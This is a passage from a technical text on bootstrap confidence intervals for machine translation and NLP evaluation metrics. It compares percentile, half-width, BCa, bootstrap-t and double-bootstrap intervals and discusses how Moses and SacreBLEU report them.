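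On a test set this large, the percentile method gave almost the same intervals as the normal approximation. Zhang and colleagues also reported standard deviations, which are enough to calculate the normal-approximation interval. For a system with a BLEU score of 0.184, both methods give 0.176 to 0.192. For the weakest system, the percentile interval is 0.068 to 0.078 and the normal-approximation interval is 0.067 to 0.077.

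### How many resamples

Hesterberg's figure of 15,000 resamples for percentile limits comes from a short calculation. Suppose that exactly 2.5% of the full bootstrap distribution, the one that infinitely many resamples would give, lies below some point. In a run of B resamples, the share below that point varies with a standard deviation of √(0.025 × 0.975/B). Hesterberg wants this share to be within a tenth of its proper value, between 2.25% and 2.75%, in 95% of runs. That requires

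1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/B) ≤ 0.0025

which gives B ≥ 14,982.

Hesterberg asks for the same tail accuracy from an interval built from the bootstrap standard error. The multiplier that leaves 2.75% in the tail is 1.919, about 2.1% less than 1.96, so the standard error must be correct to within 2.1%. Its relative simulation error is about 1/√(2B), and 1.96/√(2B) falls below 2.1% when B reaches about 4,400, which Hesterberg rounds up to 5,000.

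By the same arithmetic, a nominal 2.5th percentile from 1,000 resamples could be anywhere from about the 1.5th to the 3.5th. For the repair times, Hesterberg found that the upper limit of 25.4 hours had a standard error of 0.14 hours from simulation noise with 10,000 resamples, which implies about 0.45 hours with 1,000. For the 20 translated sentences, using Koehn's cut-offs, about 12% of runs with 1,000 resamples would give a lower limit of 76 instead of 74, compared with practically none with 10,000.

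Yet 1,000 is still a common choice, and there is a reasonable argument for it. When Efron and Tibshirani advised that 1,000 resamples were enough for an interval, they counted simulation noise together with the far larger variation between test sets. With 1,000 resamples, simulation noise moves a percentile limit by roughly 0.08 standard errors, while a different test set would typically move it by one standard error or more. Independent errors add as squares, so the noise increases the total variation by less than half a percent. Zhang and Vogel also found little simulation noise in repeated runs with 1,000 resamples, where the limits of a BLEU interval extending 4.3% either way had a standard deviation of only 0.19 percentage points.

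Hesterberg objects that the noise, though relatively small, is avoidable. He concedes that a small B need not harm coverage, since some intervals come out too long and others too short, but compares this to tossing a coin to decide between a 96% interval and a 94% one. Coverage experiments can therefore use fewer resamples than a published result should. In the simulation studies that Zrimšek and Štrumbelj tabulate, 1,000 and 2,000 are the most common values of B.

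Habit and old hardware explain much of the rest. In 1996, when computers were slow enough for the extra resamples to matter, DiCiccio and Efron called 2,000 resamples ten times too many for a standard error but not too many for an interval. Newer software often has a higher default. SciPy and nlpstats, a Python package for evaluating NLP metrics, both use 9,999. André and colleagues timed one bootstrap of 9,999 resamples for each of their metrics at each of nine test set sizes, from 10 to 250 cases. The slowest metric took 20 seconds in total across the nine sizes.

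## The half-width interval

A percentile interval takes two numbers to report, and a results table often has room for only one. The half-width interval saves a number by halving the distance between the two percentile limits and printing the result after a ± sign. If L is the 2.5th percentile of the bootstrap distribution and U is the 97.5th,

half-width = (U − L)/2

For the 20 translated sentences, L is 74 and U is 88, so the half-width is 7. Where the interval lies then depends on the number before the ± sign. Programs and authors variously use the midpoint of the two limits, the bootstrap mean or the observed score. The midpoint here is 81, and 81 ± 7 gives the original limits, 74 to 88. The bootstrap mean and the observed score are both 82, which gives 75 to 89.

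The table applies all three to the earlier examples.

| Data | Half-width | Around the midpoint | Around the bootstrap mean | Around the observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, 20 sentences | 7 | 74 to 88 | 75 to 89 | 75 to 89 |
| Accuracy, 19 of 20 right | 7.5 points | 85% to 100% | 87.5% to 102.5% | 87.5% to 102.5% |
| Average repair time, hours | 7.65 | 10.1 to 25.4 | 8.9 to 24.2 | 8.9 to 24.2 |
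| Relative risk | 1.20 | 1.31 to 3.70 | 1.01 to 3.40 | 0.91 to 3.30 |

The first three rows report plain averages, so the bootstrap mean and the observed score differ only by simulation noise. For the relative risk, all three intervals differ, and only the one around the observed score includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The half-width interval centered on the observed score is usually close to the normal-approximation interval. In three of the four rows, the half-width is between 1.9 and 2.0 bootstrap standard errors. Both intervals have the problem that they depend on the scale used. Computing the half-width interval for the logarithm of the relative risk and converting back gives 1.25 to 3.53, which excludes 1.

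The accuracy row is the exception. No resample can score above 100%, which shortens the percentile interval, and centering the shortened interval on 95% raises the lower limit to 87.5%. The half-width interval therefore excludes a true accuracy of 85%, although a model that accurate would get at least 19 of 20 right on about 18% of test sets. Its lower limit is the worst of the three, compared with 85.4% for the normal-approximation interval and 85% for the percentile interval.

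Like the percentile limits, the half-width is noisier than the bootstrap standard error. If the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal and B is 1,000, the half-width varies by about 3.0% between bootstrap runs, compared with 2.2% for the standard error.

### The midpoint, in Moses

Moses, an open-source toolkit for building machine translation systems, includes `bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl`, a Perl script by Mark Fishel. The script compares two systems by Koehn's method and also prints an interval for each system's score, which it calculates with the function `bootstrap_interval`.

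The function sorts the 1,000 resample scores, divides 1,000 by 40 to get 25, and picks the scores at positions 25 (L) and 974 (U). Perl counts from zero, so these are the 26th and 975th scores, the same ranks that Koehn used. The function returns the midpoint, L + 0.5 × (U − L), and the half-width, 0.5 × (U − L), and the script prints them with "+-" in between. Subtracting the half-width from the midpoint gives exactly L, and adding it gives exactly U.

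The midpoint is easy to mistake for the average of the resample scores, because the script stores it in a variable named scoreAvg1. The script also stores the half-width in scoreVar1, although it is not a variance. The actual score appears on the line above the interval. The script labels both systems' actual scores "hypothesis 1", so the reader has to tell them apart by their order. When the bootstrap distribution is lopsided, the midpoint can be well away from the actual score. For example, the relative risk would be reported as 2.51 ± 1.20, although the observed value is 2.10.

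The sorting step has a bug. Perl's sort compares items as text by default, so it puts "10.1" before "9.8". This is harmless for ordinary BLEU scores, which the script computes on a scale from 0 to 1. They all begin with "0.", so sorting them as text also puts them in numerical order. Perl writes numbers below 0.0001 in scientific notation, which would break the order, but only an extremely bad system would score that low (under 0.01 on the usual 100-point scale).

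Moses uses the same function for NIST scores, which can go above 10. Suppose the resample scores are normally distributed around 10.0 with a standard error of 0.1. The correct output would be about 10.00 ± 0.20. The text sort puts scores of 10 and above before scores below 10. The 26th score is then about 10.006 and the 975th is about 9.994, so the script prints an interval centered at about 10.000 with a half-width of −0.006.

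A negative half-width appears whenever at least 26 resample scores fall on each side of 10, so the user can at least see that something is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 scores reach 10, the script uses the 16th and 965th scores in numerical order, which makes both limits slightly too low, and nothing in the output looks wrong. NIST scores near 10 are quite possible, since they rise with the size of the test set. Zhang and Vogel use 8.9 and 10.3 to illustrate the problem of comparing scores from test sets of different sizes. Debian's *bootstrap_resampling.pl*, another Perl program for translation scores, explicitly sorts the scores as numbers, and the same change would correct the Moses script.

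### The bootstrap mean, in SacreBLEU

SacreBLEU is a standard program for computing BLEU and related metrics. When a user asks for an interval, it prints three numbers. The documentation gives this example for an English–German test set of about 61,000 words:

BLEU = 22.675 (μ = 22.669 ± 0.598)

The observed score is 22.675, μ is the mean score of 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and 0.598 is the half-width. The interval, μ ± 0.598, runs from 22.071 to 23.267. The code in significance.py computes the half-width as half the difference between the scores at the same two ranks that the Moses function uses, but it returns μ, whereas Moses returns the midpoint of those two scores.

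Resampling does not make μ a better estimate than the observed score, although the documentation's description of μ as "the true mean estimated from bootstrap resampling" could lead a reader to prefer it.

In this example, the choice hardly matters. The half-width implies a standard error of about 0.305, so simulation noise would move the average of 1,000 resample scores by about 0.01, which is more than the gap of 0.006 between μ and the observed score. Simulation noise in the half-width is about 0.02, so the third decimal place of 0.598 is meaningless. SacreBLEU uses a fixed random seed by default, so two people with the same data get the same digits, but this doesn't make the result more accurate.

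The interval can easily end up centered on the observed score instead. In another example from the documentation, a system's result appears as 26.7 (26.6 ± 0.7). An author with space for one score and one uncertainty would naturally write 26.7 ± 0.7, which moves the interval up by 0.1.

Either way, the half-width interval loses the asymmetry of the percentile interval, because L and U cannot be recovered from half the distance between them. Zhang and Vogel kept the asymmetry by reporting the distances below and above the median separately, although this made little difference on their large test set. For BLEU, the upper distance was longer for four systems and shorter for three, and the two never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. With 2,000 resamples, simulation noise would produce differences of about that size even if the bootstrap distributions were symmetrical. The two distances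 could differ more on a test set of 20 sentences with a few very bad translations.

### Bias counted twice

If a metric is biased, the bootstrap mean includes that bias about twice, which makes it a poor centre for both the half-width interval and the normal-approximation interval. BLEU is somewhat biased on small test sets because it is a nonlinear function of pooled counts rather than a plain average.

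Hesterberg gives the example of a normally distributed metric that is too high by a fifth of a standard error. A correct 90% interval would run from 1.84 standard errors below the observed score to 1.44 above it. The percentile interval reverses these distances, running from 1.44 below to 1.84 above.

The half-width in this case is 1.64 standard errors. The bootstrap distribution is symmetrical around its mean, so centring the interval there gives the percentile interval, with both copies of the bias. Centring it on the observed score leaves only one copy. The interval then lies entirely above the true score on 7.4% of test sets, compared with 10.7% when it is centred on the bootstrap mean and the intended 5%.

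Hesterberg has a counterexample with almost the same asymmetry but a different cause. The metric is the exponential of 0.15 times an unbiased, normally distributed quantity with a standard error of 1. The middle 90% of the bootstrap distribution reaches 22% below the observed score and 28% above it. This time the percentile interval is exactly right, because the logarithm of the metric is normally distributed. The following table gives the miss rates in both examples, calculated from the normal distribution.

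| Centre of the 90% interval | Biased metric: interval too high / too low | Exponential metric: interval too high / too low |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 7.4% / 3.3% | 2.8% / 6.9% |
| Bootstrap mean | 10.7% / 2.0% | 3.5% / 6.1% |
| Midpoint (same as percentile) | 10.7% / 2.0% | 5.0% / 5.0% |

The observed score is the best centre for the biased metric and the worst for the exponential one. Hesterberg concludes that an analyst can't tell from the asymmetry of a bootstrap distribution which way a correct interval should lean, since bias, skewness and a change of scale can all cause asymmetry. He considers the percentile interval a reasonable compromise when no more information is available.

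The bootstrap mean is never the best choice on its own in these examples. When the cause is bias, it does as badly as the percentile interval, and when the cause is the scale, it makes only part of the percentile interval's correction. In the relative-risk data, for example, the interval around the bootstrap mean starts at 1.01, between 0.91 for the interval around the observed score and 1.31 for the percentile interval.

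SacreBLEU prints both the observed score and μ, so a user can see when this might matter. A bias of 0.2 standard errors would put the two about 10% of a half-width apart. In the BLEU example above, the gap is 1% of the half-width.

### Overlapping intervals

Two systems' ± intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant, so checking for overlap, as the ± notation encourages, can mislead readers. For example, SacreBLEU's documentation compares two English–German systems on chrF, a metric based on matching character sequences. The baseline gets 55.9 ± 0.5 and a system called online-B gets 56.3 ± 0.5. The intervals, 55.4 to 56.4 and 55.8 to 56.8, overlap by more than half their width, yet SacreBLEU's paired bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.024 and marks the difference as significant.

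Requiring that two systems' intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference in scores, even when the systems are tested on different sentences. Two intervals with half-widths of 0.5 stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 1.0 apart. If the scores vary independently, the half-width of an interval for their difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, so a difference of 0.8 would be significant.

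These two systems also translated the same sentences, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The standard error of the difference is then

SE_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores across test sets. With a correlation of 0.7, the half-width for the difference falls from 0.71 to 0.39, and the observed difference of 0.4 is just large enough.

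The p-value of 0.024 makes the result look stronger than it is. SacreBLEU's paired bootstrap reproduces the results of the Moses script, which takes the absolute difference between the two systems on each resample, subtracts the average of these differences, and counts how often what remains is at least as large as the actual difference. If one system wins on nearly every resample, this counts only one tail of the distribution. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, and a 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 0 to 0.8.

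The method is even further off when two systems are nearly equal. Because it uses absolute differences, its p-value for two systems with identical scores would be only about 0.42, when it should be 1. This probably explains a discrepancy in the documentation. For the BLEU scores of the same two systems, 26.6 and 26.7, the paired bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.31, while SacreBLEU's approximate randomization test gives 0.81. Approximate randomization randomly swaps the two systems' translations of each sentence to see what differences chance would produce. The BLEU difference is not significant under either test, and the documentation recommends paired tests over intervals for single systems.

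### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not show how large the difference between two systems might be. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, argues that researchers should report a bootstrap interval for that difference. The program scores both systems on each resample, as Koehn (2004) and Zhang and Vogel (2004) did, and can construct any kind of interval from the resulting B differences. Bestgen objects that they and others used the result to decide whether a difference was significant, not to judge how much it mattered.

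Bestgen's first example compares five systems that classify opinions in laptop reviews as positive, neutral or negative. He used BCa intervals with 10,000 resamples. BERT-SPC was almost 0.05 more accurate than MemNet, and the difference was statistically significant. The interval for the difference ran from 0.013 to 0.08, so the true advantage could be large enough to matter in an application, or close to negligible. Since MemNet is also the smaller model, Bestgen would want more data before calling BERT-SPC a substantial improvement.

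The same data show how arbitrary the line between significant and not significant can be. MemNet was significantly better than a third system, TD-LSTM, but a fourth, ATAE-LSTM, was not significantly better than TD-LSTM, even though the lower limits of the two intervals were almost identical.

His other example concerns a system that estimates how strongly a tweet expresses an emotion. Its estimates for joy correlated with human ratings at 0.802, and at 0.791 when one component was removed. Bestgen repeated this comparison 20 times, each with a different split of the data into training and test sets. The p-value ranged from 0.003 to 0.293, and seven of the 20 comparisons were significant, so a researcher who ran only one could have reached either conclusion. The intervals were more consistent. Their lower limit never exceeded 0.007, so none of them established a difference large enough to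 matter. Removing a different component lowered the correlation to 0.710, and the lower limit was then at least 0.062 in all 20 comparisons.

Bestgen's approach needs both systems' output on every unit. The organisers of a shared task have all the outputs and could easily report these intervals. Other researchers can compute them only if authors release their systems' predictions, as Bestgen recommends.

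### Symmetric limits on a correlation

WMT, the annual machine translation evaluation, also tests metrics by measuring how well each metric's scores for a group of systems correlate with human judgments of those systems. Graham and Liu (2016), in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics*, examined the intervals that WMT printed after a ± sign. In the 2014 results for Czech–English, the intervals for the nine best metrics all had upper limits above 1, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The top metric's correlation was 0.993 ± 0.018.

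Graham and Liu object that ± implies a symmetrical sampling distribution, while the distribution for a correlation is skewed, and more so as the correlation gets closer to 1. BLEU's correlation was 0.909 ± 0.054, based on only five translation systems. The standard formula for correlations, which uses the inverse hyperbolic tangent, gives an interval of about 0.13 to 0.99. This interval extends 0.77 below the observed value and 0.09 above it, so a single number after ± can't describe it.

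The WMT intervals were also far too narrow because the organisers resampled the wrong unit. They resampled the human judgments but kept the same translation systems throughout, so the intervals measured the uncertainty in the human scores, not in how a metric would perform on other systems. In the 2015 English–Czech results, which covered 15 systems, one metric's lower limit was 0.006 below its correlation. The standard formula puts it 0.206 below.

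With intervals this narrow, checking for overlap leads to the opposite mistake from the chrF example. Graham and Liu looked at 23 metrics for German–English in 2015. Readers who took non-overlapping intervals to mean a real difference would have found 91 significant differences that disappeared when Graham and Liu computed intervals for the differences themselves. The WMT reports never recommended using the intervals this way, but Graham and Liu think many readers would have. Checking for overlap is a cautious test only when each interval includes all the relevant uncertainty.

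Even an interval for a difference can be too asymmetric to report with ±. One of the differences that remained significant was between metrics with correlations of 0.981 and 0.953. The difference is 0.028, and its 95% interval, 0.005 to 0.123, excludes zero. Half the length of that interval is 0.059. If the result were written as 0.028 ± 0.059, the interval would run from −0.031 to 0.087 and include zero, so the difference would appear not to be significant.

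## Skewed scores: which way each interval errs

Suppose a system translates 20 sentences. Eighteen translations score 90, and two fail badly and score 10. The average is 82, as in the earlier example with four translations at 50, but the low scores are now much further from the rest, so the skewness is −2.7 instead of −1.5.

Each failure in a resample costs 80/20 = 4 points, so a resample with K failures scores 90 − 4K. Every draw has a one-in-ten chance of picking a failure, so K follows the binomial distribution with 20 draws and probability 0.1. About 12.2% of resamples contain no failure and score 90, the highest possible score. At the other end, 4.3% contain five or more failures and 1.1% contain six or more. The 95% intervals follow from these figures:

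- **Percentile:** the top 2.5% of resamples all score 90, and the 2.5th percentile falls among the resamples with five failures, which score 70. The interval is 70 to 90.
- **Half-width:** half of that length is 10, which gives 72 to 92 around the observed score.
- **Normal-approximation:** the bootstrap standard error is 4 × √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.37, which gives 71.5 to 92.5.
- **Basic:** reflecting the percentile interval about 82 gives 74 to 94.

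The upper limits of 92, 92.5 and 94 are all above the highest mark given to any of the 20 translations, although averages that high are possible on a 100-point scale.

Suppose that every sentence of this kind scores either 90 or 10, so that the true score depends only on the failure rate. With a failure rate of 30%, the true score would be 66, and 3.5% of test sets would have two failures or fewer, which is too many to rule out 66. The lower limit should be 64.6, the true score at a failure rate of 31.7%, where the chance of two failures or fewer drops to 2.5%. The upper limit should be 89.0, the true score at a failure rate of 1.2%, where the chance of two or more failures drops to 2.5%.

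| Construction | Interval | Points below 82 | Points above 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, if marks can only be 90 or 10 | 64.6 to 89.0 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Percentile | 70 to 90 | 12 | 8 |
| Normal-approximation | 71.5 to 92.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Half-width | 72 to 92 | 10 | 10 |
| Basic | 74 to 94 | 8 | 12 |

The exact interval extends much further down than up, towards the long tail. The percentile interval is lopsided in the same direction but not by enough, and the basic interval is lopsided in the wrong direction.

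### Coverage at a 10% failure rate

Now suppose the system's true failure rate on such sentences is 10%, so its true score is 82. The number of failures in a new test set then follows the same binomial distribution, and we can work out every interval an evaluator might get.

| Failures in test set | Share of test sets | Observed score | Percentile | Half-width | Normal-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
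| 0 | 12.2% | 90 | 90 to 90 | 90 to 90 | 90 to 90 |
| 1 | 27.0% | 86 | 78 to 90 | 80 to 92 | 78.4 to 93.6 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 82 | 70 to 90 | 72 to 92 | 71.5 to 92.5 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 78 | 66 to 90 | 66 to 90 | 65.5 to 90.5 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 74 | 58 to 86 | 60 to 88 | 60.0 to 88.0 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 70 | 54 to 82 | 56 to 84 | 54.8 to 85.2 |
| 6 | 0.9% | 66 | 50 to 82 | 50 to 82 | 49.9 to 82.1 |
| 7 or more | 0.2% | 62 or less | below 82 | below 82 | below 82 |

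All three intervals cover the true score on 87.6% of test sets. They are entirely above it on 12.2% and entirely below it on 0.2%, when both figures should be 2.5%. Nearly all the misses come from test sets with no failures. Every resample of such a set scores 90, so the standard error is zero, every interval shrinks to a point, and the evaluator would report a score of 90 ± 0.

Coverage gets worse when failures are rarer. At a failure rate of 5%, 36% of test sets contain no failure, and coverage falls to 64%.

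The basic interval also reaches 87.6% coverage, but only by luck. Its lower limit is exactly 82 on test sets with one failure. If the failure rate were 10.5% instead of 10%, the true score would be 81.6, and the basic interval would miss it on all of those test sets. Its coverage would fall to 63%, while coverage for the other three intervals would be 89%.

### The gamma case

In the 20-sentence example, the few possible scores and the empty intervals obscure the effect of skewness. In Hesterberg's smoother example, the metric is an average whose values over repeated test sets follow a gamma distribution with shape 9. This distribution has a single hump, a longer tail on the right and a skewness of 2/3. An average of nine random waiting times can follow it. Because the longer tail is on the right, left and right are swapped relative to the translation example.

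In this case the standard deviation of the observed scores is a third of the true score, and the bootstrap standard error is a third of the observed score. Suppose that the true score is 100. Then 5% of test sets score below 52.2 and 5% score above 160.4. For the right coverage, a 90% interval has to just reach 100 from each of these two scores:

- An observed score of 52.2 has a standard error of 17.4. The true score is 47.8 points higher, or 2.75 standard errors.
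- An observed score of 160.4 has a standard error of 53.5. The true score is 60.4 points lower, or only 1.13 standard errors.

A correct interval therefore runs from 1.13 standard errors below the observed score to 2.75 above it. The next table compares the other constructions with this interval. The limits for the basic and half-width intervals follow from Hesterberg's percentile limits, and the miss rates follow from the gamma distribution.

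| 90% interval | Limits, in standard errors | Interval too high / too low |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.13, +2.75 | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| Percentile | −1.43, +1.81 | 1.1% / 11.5% |
| Normal-approximation | −1.64, +1.64 | 0.2% / 13.4% |
| Half-width, around the observed score | −1.62, +1.62 | 0.3% / 13.7% |
| Basic | −1.81, +1.43 | under 0.1% / 16.2% |

When scores have a long right tail, the interval should extend further above the average than below it. Many people would expect the opposite, because a few very large values may have pulled the average up. Hesterberg explains that a test set drawn from such scores may contain too few large values, which makes both the average and the standard error too small. The interval then has to extend many standard errors upwards to reach the true score. If the test set contains too many large values, the average is too high, but the standard error is also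 too large, so a smaller multiple of it is enough to reach down to the true score.

The same thing happens with the translations, where the tail is on the left. Test sets that overestimate the score also tend to have smaller standard errors. A test set with one failure scores 86 with a standard error of 3.9, while one with five failures scores 70 with a standard error of 7.7.

### A third of the correction

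For averages, Hesterberg gives formulas that show how far each interval should shift. Let κ = skewness/(6√n), where the skewness is that of the unit scores. The percentile interval is approximately

θ̂ + (s/√n) × (κ(z² − 1) ± z)

and a t interval corrected for skewness is

θ̂ + (s/√n) × (κ(2t² + 1) ± t)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution. When n is large, t is also close to 1.96. The percentile interval then shifts towards the long tail by 2.84κ standard errors and the corrected interval by 8.68κ, so the percentile interval makes about a third of the necessary correction. In the 90% gamma example it makes a little less than a quarter. The half-width interval around the observed score makes none of it, because averaging the two distances removes the shift.

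For the 20 sentences, Hesterberg's simple estimate of the skewness gives κ = −0.092, and the corrected t interval is 65.5 to 88.6, within a point of the exact interval at each end. The corrected interval needs no resampling, but it applies only to averages and can go wrong when n is small and the skewness is large. With these 20 sentences, the upper limit starts to fall once t exceeds 2.72. A 99% interval uses a t of 2.86, so it would need the adjustment Hesterberg recommends, which is to hold the limit at its highest value.

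### How many units make skewness harmless

The skewness of a mean of n scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Hesterberg used an exponential population, which has many small values, a few large ones and a skewness of 2, to test how large a sample each 95% interval needs before its miss rate on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5% (between 2.25% and 2.75%). The ordinary t interval needs about 5,000 units, compared with the 30 in a common textbook rule, and the t interval with a bootstrap standard error needs the same. The percentile interval needs about 2,400 and the basic interval more than 8,000.

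The figure for the t interval follows from an approximation. In large samples, skewness changes the miss rate on each side by about

κ(2z² + 1) × φ(z)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, 0.058 at 1.96. Setting this equal to 0.0025 gives n ≈ 1,145 × skewness². For the exponential population that is about 4,600, slightly below the simulated value. For a population like the 20 sentences, with a skewness of −2.7, it is about 8,100, and even that leaves out the error caused by the gaps between possible scores.

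Skew can also affect intervals on large samples of real data. Besides the 23 repairs for a competitor's customers, Verizon had records of 1,664 repairs for its own customers. Hesterberg found that a 95% t interval for their average time would lie entirely below the true average about 3.5% of the time, which is 39% more often than the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval would do so 28% more often than intended. Reducing the t interval's excess from 39% to 10% would take about 16 times as many repairs.

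Rules based only on two-sided coverage require fewer units, because skewness raises the miss rate on one side and lowers it on the other, so most of the error cancels in the total. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, quotes one such rule from Boos and Hughes-Oliver, who suggest n ≥ (5.66 × skewness)² for a t interval with at least 94% coverage. For an exponential population, that is only 128 units.

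An interval is called first-order accurate if its one-sided error shrinks like 1/√n, and second-order accurate if it shrinks like 1/n. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many units with a first-order interval and 10 times as many with a second-order one. The normal-approximation and percentile intervals are first-order accurate. BCa and the bootstrap-t, described next, are second-order accurate under fairly general conditions, but this describes their behavior at large n, and their results on small test sets are mixed.

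### BCa: moving the percentiles

BCa uses the same B resample scores as the percentile interval but reads off different percentiles. DiCiccio and Efron define it with two numbers, a bias correction z₀ and an acceleration a. The acceleration describes how quickly the standard error changes as the true score changes. The steps for a 95% interval are:

1. Find the share of resample scores below the observed score, and convert it to a position on the standard normal curve. This is z₀. A share of 50% gives z₀ = 0.
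2. Leave out each unit in turn and recompute the metric on the other n − 1. Subtract each of these n scores from their average to get U₁ to Uₙ. Then a = ΣUᵢ³ / (6 × (ΣUᵢ²)^1.5). For a plain average, this equals the skewness of the marks divided by 6√n.
3. For the lower limit set z = −1.96, for the upper limit set z = 1.96, and compute the adjusted share

   Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

   where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point.
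4. Report the resample scores at those two percentiles.

If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns 2.5% and 97.5% for a 95% interval, and BCa is the same as the percentile interval. In Hesterberg's gamma case, z₀ and a are both about 0.111. For a 90% interval (z = ±1.645), the formula then replaces the 5th and 95th percentiles with the 11.5th and 98.9th. These lie 1.13 standard errors below the observed score and 2.75 above it, exactly where the endpoints should be. For a gamma distribution with shape 10, DiCiccio and Efron likewise found that the formula matched the right answer to three decimal places over most of the range they plotted.

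BCa needs no formula for the standard error, which makes it practical for F1 or BLEU. It requires computing the metric n more times. Like the percentile interval, it gives equivalent results under any monotone rescaling of the score.

A weakness of step 1 is that its result depends on how ties are counted. For the 20 sentences, 32.3% of resamples score below 82 and another 28.5% score exactly 82. If ties count as not below, z₀ is −0.46 and the interval is 58 to 86. MedCalc, a statistics program, counts half of the ties as below, as does Owen in his experiments, which gives a z₀ of −0.09 and an interval of 66 to 90. Most users never see this choice, but it moves the lower limit by 8 points and the upper limit by 4. Counting half of the ties brings the lower limit much closer to that of the exact interval.

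The lower limit of 66 is the 0.4th percentile, about the fourth-lowest of 1,000 resample scores. Simulation noise is larger that far into the tail, so BCa needs more resamples than the percentile interval when the correction is large.

Step 1 fails if no resample can score below the observed score, because z₀ is then minus infinity. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj got no BCa interval for a population's 5th percentile from samples of eight or fewer units, because the estimate is then the lowest value in the sample and a resample can't contain anything lower. BCa also can't extend an interval for an average beyond the lowest and highest marks in the test set, since all its limits are resample scores.

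### The bootstrap-t: building a table for the data

An ordinary t interval takes its multipliers from a table that assumes normally distributed scores. When the scores are skewed, the average and its standard error are correlated. They rise and fall together if the long tail is on the right, and move in opposite directions if it is on the left. As a result, the t statistic

t = (θ̂ − θ)/SE

does not follow Student's t distribution. Hesterberg shows that for an average it is about twice as skewed as the average itself, in the opposite direction. The bootstrap-t estimates the actual distribution of t by resampling:

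1. Compute the observed score θ̂ and its standard error, SE.
2. For each resample, compute the score θ̂\* and a standard error SE\* from that resample alone. Then compute t\* = (θ̂\* − θ̂)/SE\*.
3. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B values of t\*.
4. Report θ̂ − (97.5th percentile) × SE as the lower limit and θ̂ − (2.5th percentile) × SE as the upper limit.

As in the basic interval, the upper percentile sets the lower limit and vice versa. This reversal does less harm here because the gap between observed and true scores, once divided by the standard error, depends much less on the true score.

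For Verizon's 1,664 repairs, the bootstrap-t interval extends 0.646 hours below the average and 0.762 above it. The percentile interval extends 0.683 below and 0.718 above, making it less than a third as lopsided. The t interval corrected for skewness, at 0.648 and 0.765, almost matches the bootstrap-t. In a smaller example with 20 HIV patients, DiCiccio and Efron drew resamples from a fitted normal distribution and found that the 5th and 95th percentiles of t\* were −1.38 and 2.62 instead of −1.645 and 1.645. The resulting 90% interval for the correlation was 0.45 to 0.87, close to the exact 0.47 to 0.86.

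The bootstrap-t needs a standard error for every resample. For an average, the usual formula gives it. For a metric without a formula, the program can draw a second set of resamples from each resample and take the standard deviation of their scores. With 1,000 resamples and 100 more drawn from each, it computes the metric 101,000 times. The bootstrap-t also depends on the metric's scale, and it does poorly on correlations unless the analyst transforms them first.

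DiCiccio and Efron warn that the bootstrap-t can be numerically unstable and give very long intervals. For the 20 sentences, it gives an interval with an upper limit of 90.3 and no lower limit. A resample without failures scores 90, 8 points above the observed score, and has a standard error of zero, so its t\* is infinite. Since 12.2% of resamples have no failures, the 97.5th percentile of t\*, which sets the lower limit, is also infinite.

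This problem is rare when all the scores differ, because a resample then has a standard error of zero only if it consists of one unit repeated n times. This has probability n^(1 − n), which is already below 0.2% with five units. Owen points out that tied scores make the problem far more common. When he drew whole numbers from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, some intervals were still infinite with 19 units.

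An ordinary resample weights each unit by the number of times it was drawn, which is often zero. Owen's remedy is to draw each unit's weight from a beta distribution that produces many values close to zero but never zero itself. As long as the marks are not all equal, the standard error of a reweighted test set is then always positive and the interval is always finite, though it can still be very long. Owen's proof that t\* has a finite mean square requires three different marks in the test set, or two marks that each occur at least three times. The proof does not cover the 20 sentences, because they have only two failures.

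### The double bootstrap: testing the interval on itself

The double bootstrap adjusts the percentiles by measuring how well the percentile interval works in a simulated world where the truth is known. The test set plays the part of the population there, so the true score is θ̂. Each resample plays the part of a test set, and resampling it again gives a percentile interval that either contains θ̂ or misses it. As Zrimšek and Štrumbelj describe it, the program does the following:

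1. Draw B resamples as usual and compute their scores.
2. From each resample, draw a second set of resamples, and record the share of their scores that are below θ̂.
3. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B recorded shares.
4. Use these two numbers as the new percentiles, and read the limits from the scores in step 1.

If the percentile interval worked perfectly, the recorded shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and step 3 would return 2.5% and 97.5%. If it misses too often on one side, step 3 returns a more extreme percentile on that side. The same method can calibrate other intervals, and DiCiccio and Efron applied it to a fast approximation of BCa, using data from their 20 patients. For the measure of spread discussed earlier, they had to use the nominal 99.4% limit to get an estimated coverage of 95%, and they called a correction of that size worrisome.

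Second-level resampling requires no formula for a standard error, only computing time. With a thousand resamples and a thousand second-level resamples of each, the metric must be computed about a million times. That is feasible for BLEU with stored match counts, but not for a metric that takes a second to compute, which would need more than 11 days on one processor.

On the 20 sentences, the double bootstrap fails for much the same reason as the bootstrap-t. When a resample contains no failures, resampling it again can only give 90, so the share of scores below 82 is zero. Because 12.2% of resamples contain no failures, the 2.5th percentile of the recorded shares is also zero. The lower limit is therefore the lowest score among the B resamples, and the upper limit is 90. With B = 1,000, the lower limit would usually be 62 or 58, depending on the random seed, and it would tend to drop further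 as B increased.

### When the tail is missing

None of these corrections helps the evaluator whose 20 translations all scored 90. The bias correction and the acceleration are undefined, every t\* is zero divided by zero, and the second-level resamples, like the first, contain only 90s. Owen follows the convention of reporting a single point in such cases.

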